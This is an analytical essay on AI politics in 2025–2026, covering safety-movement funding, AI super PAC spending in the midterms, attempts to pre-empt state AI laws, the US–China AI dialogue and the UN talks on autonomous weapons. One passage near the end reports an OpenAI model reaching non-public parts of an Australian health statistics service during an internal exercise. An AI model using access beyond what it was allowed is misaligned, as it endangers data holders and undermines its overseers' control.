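Critics of the safety movement say that a few rich people pay for it, and there is a good deal of truth in this. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a pipeline that has placed people in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The movement may come to depend even more on wealthy donors. Sun expects billions more from philanthropists, including the OpenAI Foundation and people who will get rich when AI companies go public.

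Another charge is that safety groups serve the leading companies by promoting rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. The best evidence concerns Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and transparency and says it has raised $80 million. Anthropic gave it $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A quarter of the money therefore came from a company that the group's proposals would regulate. The group's organisers say the surge in donations is a reaction to spending by pro-industry super PACs, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its donation.

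The charge is much less convincing against ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute, because a ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from building what they are trying to build. Public Citizen's lawsuit names Anthropic first among the companies it seeks to stop, and also names the OpenAI Foundation, one of the donors Sun expects to spend heavily.

Safety groups in turn accuse the companies of buying influence. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing Leading the Future, a $100 million network that would support AI-friendly candidates in both parties. The industry can reply that its opponents have also set up political committees, and that its own backers are on record, so the public can see who benefits from the network.

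The accusation that companies pose as grassroots movements fits Build American AI better. Its name suggests a group of patriotic citizens, and viewers of its advertisements would have to look up who paid for them. But safety groups can also make support look larger than it is. ControlAI reports that its online tools have helped more than 30,000 people send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers, or about five each. Unlike an advertisement, these messages show that real people chose to write, but an office that counts messages instead of senders would overestimate how many.

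## Campaign money and the 2026 US midterm elections

Both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Super PACs focused on AI spent between $72 million and $79 million on House and Senate races, and most of the candidates they backed won their primaries. But many of those candidates would have won anyway, and the results of close races in November were tied much more closely to party than to AI money.

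### How a super PAC turns money into influence

A super PAC may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with one. It pays for its own advertisements and hopes the winner will be grateful. The cheapest way to earn goodwill is to support candidates who would probably win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which a group spreads fairly small sums over many safe seats. The group rewards friendly politicians and builds an impressive record of victories.

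Punishing an opponent costs more, but every other member of Congress can see it. In 2024, Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. When he lost, it announced that he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency. Fairshake may not have decided the race, since Donald Trump carried Ohio easily that year, but senators who believe it did have a reason to be careful about opposing the industry.

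The advertisements often have little to do with the sponsor's business. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, an AI super PAC spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling the Republican Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement mentioned technology only as an investment that would help "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In Illinois the same month, AI and crypto groups promised Democratic voters that the candidates they backed would fight Trump (Fortune, 2026). Candidates who win this way may feel indebted to the AI industry, but their victories are not evidence of what voters think about AI.

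Such money probably changes few results in November. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate was zero. They found more persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where people can't simply vote for their party. Most of the experiments tested visits, calls and letters rather than television, so they are weaker evidence about the advertisements that super PACs mainly buy. Still, the findings suggest that a group hoping to change who sits in Congress should spend early, as the AI groups did.

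### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and federal pre-emption of state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). It supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. From the start, it threatened to run negative advertisements against candidates whose AI policies would "stifle innovation", according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

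A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead its non-profit, Public First Action (Arizona Capitol Times (2026)). It also has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for the Democrats and Defending Our Values for the Republicans. Gage puts Anthropic's gifts to the non-profit at $40 million, twice the amount known in June. Anthropic does not allow the non-profit to spend this money on elections, though the gifts could free other donations for elections. Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge (2026)).

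The two networks' policies are closer than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that both want some guardrails, including protection for children online. They differ most on pre-emption, though Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws. Neither network's main aims include an agreement with other countries, so the election was not fought over international control of AI.

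The exact amount of money each side had is hard to determine. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, a tally of federal filings cited in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) showed Leading the Future with just over $75 million. Some of the gap may be money held by affiliates that do not file with the Federal Election Commission.

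Neither network is fully open about its money. Public First Action does not disclose its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

According to the figures Gage uses, groups that favour stricter AI rules had spent $44.4 million on federal candidates by 6 November, about 1.6 times the $27.9 million spent by groups that favour light regulation. Much of the money on both sides came from people who build or invest in AI. These figures exclude state elections, for which super PACs funded by Meta had $65 million ready.

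### The New York primary

Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42 percent, supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member seeking the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Bores had helped write the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. The network supported the final version of the RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties. CNBC reports that it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. The network had come to accept the law, so punishing its author makes more sense as a warning to legislators elsewhere than as an attempt to change policy in New York.

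Public First spent about $15 million defending Bores, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million from all the pro-safety groups together. By any of these counts, far more AI money supported Bores than opposed him.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote. The result is weak evidence that the attacks worked, because Lasher was the favourite and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

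Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, said he thought the network knew it was not responsible, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The network may also not have wanted to draw attention to a winner who had just rebuked it.

Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator considering an AI bill could see from the spending in New York that the industry might spend $8 million to stop her, but also that its rivals might spend twice as much to help her. Fairshake's threat in 2024 was simpler because no comparable group defended the candidates it attacked.

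Bores thinks the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". This is plausible, though he has an interest in saying so. News organisations across the country covered a primary that would otherwise have mattered mainly in Manhattan, and Sledge suggests that the race pushed the industry out of the limelight. It's less clear that the spending made voters care more about AI, which still ranked last in his own organisation's September poll.

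### Leading the Future's retreat from contested races

The AI groups were much more cautious after the primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million across its network. Stan reports that it eventually spent about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million.

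Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. A lobby that wants friends in both parties also has good reason to avoid contested races, because they decide which party controls Congress and the lobby risks making enemies of the winners. Leading the Future says it is planning for several elections, including 2028, which would also be a reason to save money. But Sam Altman of OpenAI, who is close to the group's donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

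Its largest spending in a contested race supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Reported totals range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

Analysts disagree about how many competitive races Leading the Future lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, says South Carolina was the only competitive race it entered. Gage adds the defeats of Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. The network spent its $509,000 for Buckhout on her spring primary, which she won before losing in November, so that spending can count as a success or a failure. Gage also says that Leading the Future lost every competitive race, but she lists the Democrat Jared Moskowitz in Florida separately from its wins in safe seats, so his race looks like a competitive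 one that it won.

### AI money and crypto money

Many accounts of the election say the AI and crypto industries spent $250 million and lost badly. About $170 million of that was crypto money. White's tracker lists $79 million in AI spending across 68 seats, while the tracker Gage uses lists $72.3 million.

Counting crypto and AI spending together makes the AI groups' losses look much larger than they were. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. The super PACs' preferred candidates lost nine of them, after the groups had spent $74.7 million on those races. But $64 million of this was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race, which Brown won to return to the Senate. Crypto groups also supplied most of the money in the races the super PACs won, including $13.5 million from Fairshake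 in Nebraska.

The table separates AI money from crypto money in the races for which White gives an AI figure. A dash means that she lists no crypto money on the same side.

| Race | AI group and whom it backed or opposed | AI money | Crypto money on the same side | Did the AI group's side win? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for Graham (R) | $4.1m | – | No |
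| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Rogers (R) | $1.0m | $810,000 | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Collins (R) | $810,000 | – | No |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Hinson (R) | $171,000 | $700,000 | No |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Marshall (R) | $81,000 | – | No |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, for Marques (R) | $960,000 | $200,000 | No |
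| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, for Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | – | No |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, against Buckhout (R) | $612,000 | – | Yes |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, against Evans (R) | $600,000 | – | Yes |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Ricketts (R) | $263,000 | $13.9m | Yes |

*Source: White. Amounts are approximate, and some of the money went to primaries.*

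Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that supports the industry. The Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include AI workers and teachers' unions, opposes candidates the industry backs. The Republican lost every race in the table except Nebraska's, whether the AI money came from supporters or opponents of regulation.

Public First's results also split by party. Gage names four Democrats it supported, and all four won. They include Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047, who won a seat in San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel, who beat Evans in Colorado. Of the five Republicans she names, only Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

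Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but if voters had been choosing candidates for their views on AI, the Republicans Public First supported should have done better. Many voters probably didn't know where those Republicans stood on AI, or cared more about their party.

### Why high win rates prove little

Success rates for these groups are usually above 90 percent. By the end of June, 25 of the 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future who had faced a primary had won, according to CNBC. Public First had won 10 of 11 races, and its only losing candidate was Bores. The two networks want different laws, so their success rates cannot both be due to voters preferring their policies. The simplest explanation is that both chose mostly strong candidates and seldom opposed each other. Kovacevich notes that AI groups usually support incumbents,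 who nearly always win.

Fairshake's figures show why a win rate is a poor measure of influence. Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. If it had lost every competitive race, it could still have reported a success rate of about 80 percent. About half of the money it spent, however, supported losing candidates.

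Groups that attack candidates can mislead in the same way. Two groups hostile to the AI industry, the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, reported that all 11 of their targets in the general election lost. Both had targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people. Nine were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, is the only one whose defeat the national swing clearly can't explain.

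A low success rate would not prove that the money was wasted either, because election results don't measure any goodwill it earned. A member of Congress in a safe seat still votes on AI bills, and money that earned her goodwill may matter more than money that failed to elect somebody else.

### Did voters punish the industry?

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that anger over data centres helped Democrats win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed their victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted by Merchant (2026) in *A generative election*. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate halt to new data centres.

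The best evidence comes from 41 local ballot measures on data centres, because voters could decide that one question without choosing a party. The industry lost 40 and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. But communities tend to hold such votes where residents already object to a project, so opposition may be weaker elsewhere. The results are also weak evidence of attitudes to AI itself, since someone can vote against a noisy data centre and still like chatbots.

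Two polls seem to conflict on how much AI mattered in the national vote. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll from shortly before the election, in which fewer than 0.5 percent named either as the most important issue.

Both results can be right because the Siena poll let people name any single issue, whereas NBC asked directly about AI and data centres, and a voter can have several major factors. A voter worried about her electricity bill might name the cost of living in the Siena poll and still tell NBC that data centres were a major factor. Neither poll measured how many people voted differently because of AI. Many who called it a major factor were presumably Democrats who would have voted for their party anyway.

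The national swing was large enough to explain most of the results without AI. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, and Gage's later count has them taking more than 40 House seats. They won a Senate seat in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, for the first time since 1932. Even Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) acknowledges that voters were also angry about high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. Hashim concludes that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

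That is probably right about most races, but AI could still have added a little to the swing. White sees the November defeats as evidence of a backlash against heavy spending by technology companies. But the three Fairshake-backed candidates who lost competitive general elections were all Republicans, so they could have lost for the same reasons as Republicans whom no technology company supported. A better test would compare Democratic gains in districts where the industry's spending was heavy and well known with those in similar districts where it spent nothing.

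There is some direct evidence that AI campaign money has become unpopular. *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports an October poll that found it more damaging than support from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby group. But people who dislike a donor when a pollster mentions it may never learn who paid for the advertisements they see, especially when the ads are about Trump.

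Politicians can make sure voters learn about the AI industry's campaign spending. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs throughout his campaign for the Utah state Senate and won in June. The Guardrails Alliance wants other candidates to do the same, and says its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic". If enough candidates believe it is, they may refuse the industry's help even in safe seats, where the industry has so far bought goodwill most cheaply.

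## What public pressure has changed in AI policy

Between 2025 and 2026, Congress repeatedly failed to override state AI laws, which most voters wanted to keep. The American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and a UN conference agreed to start work on rules for weapons that choose their own targets. The public favoured at least part of each result, but people with more direct power over the decisions often wanted the same thing, so it is hard to tell how much the public contributed.

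### The first attempt to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

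Supporters chose that bill because the Senate could pass it with a simple majority under special budget rules, whereas most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Those rules require every clause to deal with money, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband funds.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the ban, and so did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Child safety groups and musicians opposed it too. Cruz tried to win over Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a new law protecting singers from AI imitations of their voices. The two senators agreed on a five-year ban with exemptions for child safety and performers' rights. Blackburn withdrew her support about a day later, saying the text could still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators,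 and conservatives". The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Far fewer senators opposed pre-emption than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause. Once Blackburn had changed her mind and the ban looked lost, few senators had reason to go on record in favour of it.

It also reveals little about the influence of public opinion. Later polls, apart from TechNet's, found majorities against blocking state laws. But governors and attorneys general had their own reason to object, since the ban would have taken power away from them, and they could reach Republican senators directly. Blackburn named groups that were already organised. She also had a reason to defend Tennessee's authority, since she announced a run for governor five weeks later. Public opinion probably helped mainly by letting senators keep state laws in place without fear of angering a majority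 of voters.

### The executive order of December 2025

Republicans tried again that autumn to block state enforcement of AI laws. Quinlan (2025) reported in November, in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, that they were circulating new language, and they considered adding it to the annual military spending bill. Thirty-six attorneys general objected, and party leaders gave up in early December.

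Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. A president can't repeal a state law, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told other departments to list burdensome state laws and look for federal money to withhold. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, most rules on data centres, and rules on states' own use of AI. A few days earlier his AI adviser, David Sacks, had tried to reassure critics about "child safety, communities, creators, and censorship".

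These exemptions are better evidence than the Senate vote of whose pressure counted. Large majorities of Americans support both safety testing for advanced AI and protections for children, so polling can't explain why only child safety got an exemption. Child safety groups had organised supporters in both parties and could describe children who had been harmed, while people asking for rules on advanced models mostly had to describe disasters that hadn't happened.

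The order did not stop states from passing laws. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act later that month.

### What Congress offered the states in 2026

Supporters of pre-emption offered more in return for it in 2026. The Great American AI Act, a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes a freeze on state laws that would last three years instead of ten and apply to laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The draft would also extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks and make some existing AI programmes permanent. Trahan is a Democrat, but House Democrats rejected the plan within hours, Tech Times reported.

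By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Both the House draft and the September Senate draft would override state laws, but the Senate draft offered stronger federal rules in return.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators of AI models would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard to prove before anyone had used it. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said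 this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules offered in return | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House clause, May 2025 | No enforcement of most laws for ten years | None | The Senate removed it |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | Five-year ban with exemptions | None | Blackburn withdrew |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and threats to funding | None | States kept passing laws |
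| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits of leading developers | House Democrats rejected it |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Federal override | Duty of care, power to block models | Not law by early December |
| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Override of some laws | Power to block models through a court | Anthropic promised changes |

Public opinion may have helped push lawmakers to offer more in exchange for pre-empting state AI laws. The largest group in the AI Policy Institute's June survey wanted states to regulate AI until Congress did. These voters would reject the 2025 ban but might accept the Senate draft. A simpler explanation is that an ordinary bill needs votes from Democratic senators, who would not give up state laws without getting something in return. The hacking by AI models may have influenced the later drafts, but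 it became public only after the House draft came out.

The dispute over Anthropic's draft also concerned details that polls rarely cover. The safety advocates who objected had read the text, but a voter who wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous model could approve of either the Senate draft or Anthropic's, depending on how a pollster described them. Public opinion can push Congress to pass a law, but the people who negotiate the wording decide much of how strong it is.

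### The US–China dialogue before the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials discussed AI before it became a prominent public worry. They held talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 but agreed on a regular dialogue only at their Washington summit four months later.

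The hacking disclosures and the company heads' call for a slowdown came in between. By mid-September, worry about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the summit's agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The two sides kept American chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

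China's commerce ministry said that China and the US had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). So this time, the officials who discussed AI were also negotiating tariffs.

The White House and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a channel for reporting incidents, and another round of talks in November. Neither government said which incidents would count. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

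### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said that Trump had ordered the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He expected it to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither subject, and a week later the governments still had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not said who would staff the alert channel or what either side should do after a warning.

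Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's state news agency reported that Xi asked for closer coordination on the security risks of AI, and that Trump asked for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The report does not mention a session of the AI dialogue. The promised round may have been delayed, or the governments may have considered the presidents' conversation enough.

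It doesn't mention the pledge on military AI either, which Bessent announced the next day as one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne reported that Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then said no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A single drone strike might be covered by the first version but not the second. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

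### Why the two governments agreed to talk

Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but the September agreement does nothing to slow it down. Trump had been telling reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

The hacking incidents probably explain the agreement better than public pressure does. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. If a model did that to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might think the United States had attacked them. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to manage shared risks and misunderstandings. His silence about voters is weak evidence that they didn't matter, since politicians rarely admit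 to following polls, but one would expect officials worried about a misunderstanding to want an alert channel.

Company heads also pushed for cooperation. Shortly before the summit, OpenAI called for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Sam Altman attended the state dinner the next day, but so did Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who had opposed the call for a slowdown. The executives who wanted "pacing" got a channel for reporting accidents, but no limits were placed on them or their rivals.

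Strategic interest explains what both governments left out. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new chip restrictions that covered even the chips Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons also suggests that the governments will make such promises without much public pressure.

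Most likely, then, strategic interest set the limits of the agreement and the hacking gave it a practical purpose. Public concern may have affected the timing. The summit took place less than six weeks before the midterm elections, when a president who opposed regulation had good reason to show he was doing something about AI. No public record of the decision confirms this, and a summit with Xi was going to include some announcement anyway.

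### How public opinion could count in China

Xi faces no competitive election, but Chinese officials sometimes respond to complaints. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu sent online requests for help to more than 2,000 Chinese county governments. About a third responded, and counties were considerably more likely to respond when the request threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials. This is strong evidence that pressure affects local services, but much weaker evidence that it would affect Xi's negotiations with Trump.

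In foreign policy, the government can decide when the public gets a say. Jessica Chen Weiss argues in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that Chinese leaders allow nationalist protests when they want to look constrained and stop them when they want room to compromise. They allowed anti-American protests in 1999, after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and prevented them in 2001, after a collision with an American spy plane. AI has not produced comparable protests over foreign policy. Such protests would more likely be about chip controls than about the risk of extinction, and would make an agreement harder to reach.

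Scientists may have an easier route to influence, as they did in the Soviet Union under Gorbachev. Andrew Yao, one of China's most honoured computer scientists, has signed joint statements on AI dangers with Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers, and Xi wrote him a personal letter in 2024. The letter shows that the leadership respects Yao, but not that he was the source of Xi's remarks about human control.

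### The campaign against autonomous weapons and its model

Lethal autonomous weapons can find and attack targets without a person approving each strike. A coalition of human rights and disarmament groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and UN talks on these weapons began the following year. Several of the campaign's organisers had worked on the treaty that banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and hoped to repeat that success.

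The landmine campaign started with six organisations in 1992. Governments were discussing mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, and in 1996 they agreed to only modest restrictions. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, responded by inviting willing states to sign a complete ban by the end of the following year. These states negotiated outside the convention and could decide by a two-thirds vote. In December 1997, 122 governments signed.

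The United States, Russia and China never joined, so the ban's supporters had given up universal membership in exchange for a strong rule. That worked well while most members felt safe. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some of Russia's neighbours pulled back because they feared its army, which the treaty had never bound. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving, and Ukraine said it was suspending its membership. Finland's parliament approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18.

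### What the public thinks of killer robots

Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries in December 2020 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. On average, 62 percent opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war and 21 percent supported it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Majorities opposed it even in countries developing such weapons, including Russia (58 percent), the United States (55 percent) and China (53 percent). Most Americans surveyed by the University of Maryland also supported a treaty against such weapons.

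Campaigners use such polls to make legal as well as political arguments. Under the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, people in war are protected by principles that include "the dictates of public conscience", even where no specific treaty applies. Campaigners argue that if most people find a weapon abhorrent, it may already be unlawful.

In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz tested how firm that opposition is. He thought earlier American polls were misleading because they had asked about autonomous weapons without context, so he ran two survey experiments that varied the circumstances. People were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops.

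The Ipsos question, by comparison, did not mention an enemy that already had the weapons. Horowitz's result therefore gives good reason to doubt that the public would support a ban by one country, especially now that several armies are working on autonomous weapons. It is weaker evidence against public support for a treaty, because a treaty that also bound rival countries would remove much of the reason to build the weapons. Americans made the same distinction over nuclear testing in the 1950s. But a treaty without Russia would not reassure its members in this way, and the landmine withdrawals suggest that governments react to an outside threat much as Horowitz's respondents did.

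### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Members of the conventional weapons convention met in Geneva from 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and the Pope and the Red Cross wanted binding rules. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on such rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil's ambassador said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

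About 100 countries backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported. All 128 member states had to agree. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words. Around four in the morning on 21 November, they agreed to develop rules by 2028 but left open whether those rules would be legally binding.

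The chair called this a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Both views have merit, since the talks had gone on for more than ten years before producing a commitment to write rules, but an army can put many drones into service in two years, and the final text could still be voluntary.

Public opinion probably helped put the subject on the agenda, through a campaign that spent years persuading smaller governments and religious leaders. But public opinion seems to have had little effect on the countries that make the weapons. The American delegation opposed binding rules in the same week that Bessent praised a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions. The two positions are compatible if the aim is to reassure the public and China without giving up any legal freedom.

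### Why the results differed

| | State AI laws | US–China dialogue | Autonomous weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salience for American voters | Low for pre-emption itself, higher for child safety | Moderate worry about AI, little demand for talks | Probably very low |
| Organised opposition to what most people wanted | Technology companies and the White House | Little to an alert channel, much more to a slowdown | The governments and armed forces that want the weapons |
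| Veto points | The Senate's rules helped to protect state laws | None for talks | Any of 128 member states could block an agreement |

Organised opposition explains more of the difference than salience, which explains little because few Americans voted mainly on any of these decisions. Technology companies wanted pre-emption badly, but governors and attorneys general from both parties opposed it. Nobody with comparable power in Washington or Moscow spoke for the majority that opposed autonomous weapons.

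The power to block decisions mattered most, and it sometimes helped the public. State AI laws already existed, so their defenders only had to stop Congress from acting. Supporters of a weapons treaty needed every government to agree, including those with the most to lose. Trump could start or end a dialogue with China on his own authority. A treaty limiting advanced AI would be in the weakest position, because its supporters would need the consent of both China and the Senate.

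Some observers in Geneva want the 100 or so willing countries to write a treaty elsewhere, as the landmine campaigners did. That would remove Russia's veto, but it would also leave out Russia and probably the United States. This made sense for landmines, because a country that gave them up made its own fields safer whatever its neighbours did. It makes much less sense for advanced AI while most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, since a ban signed by everyone else would stop very little AI development.
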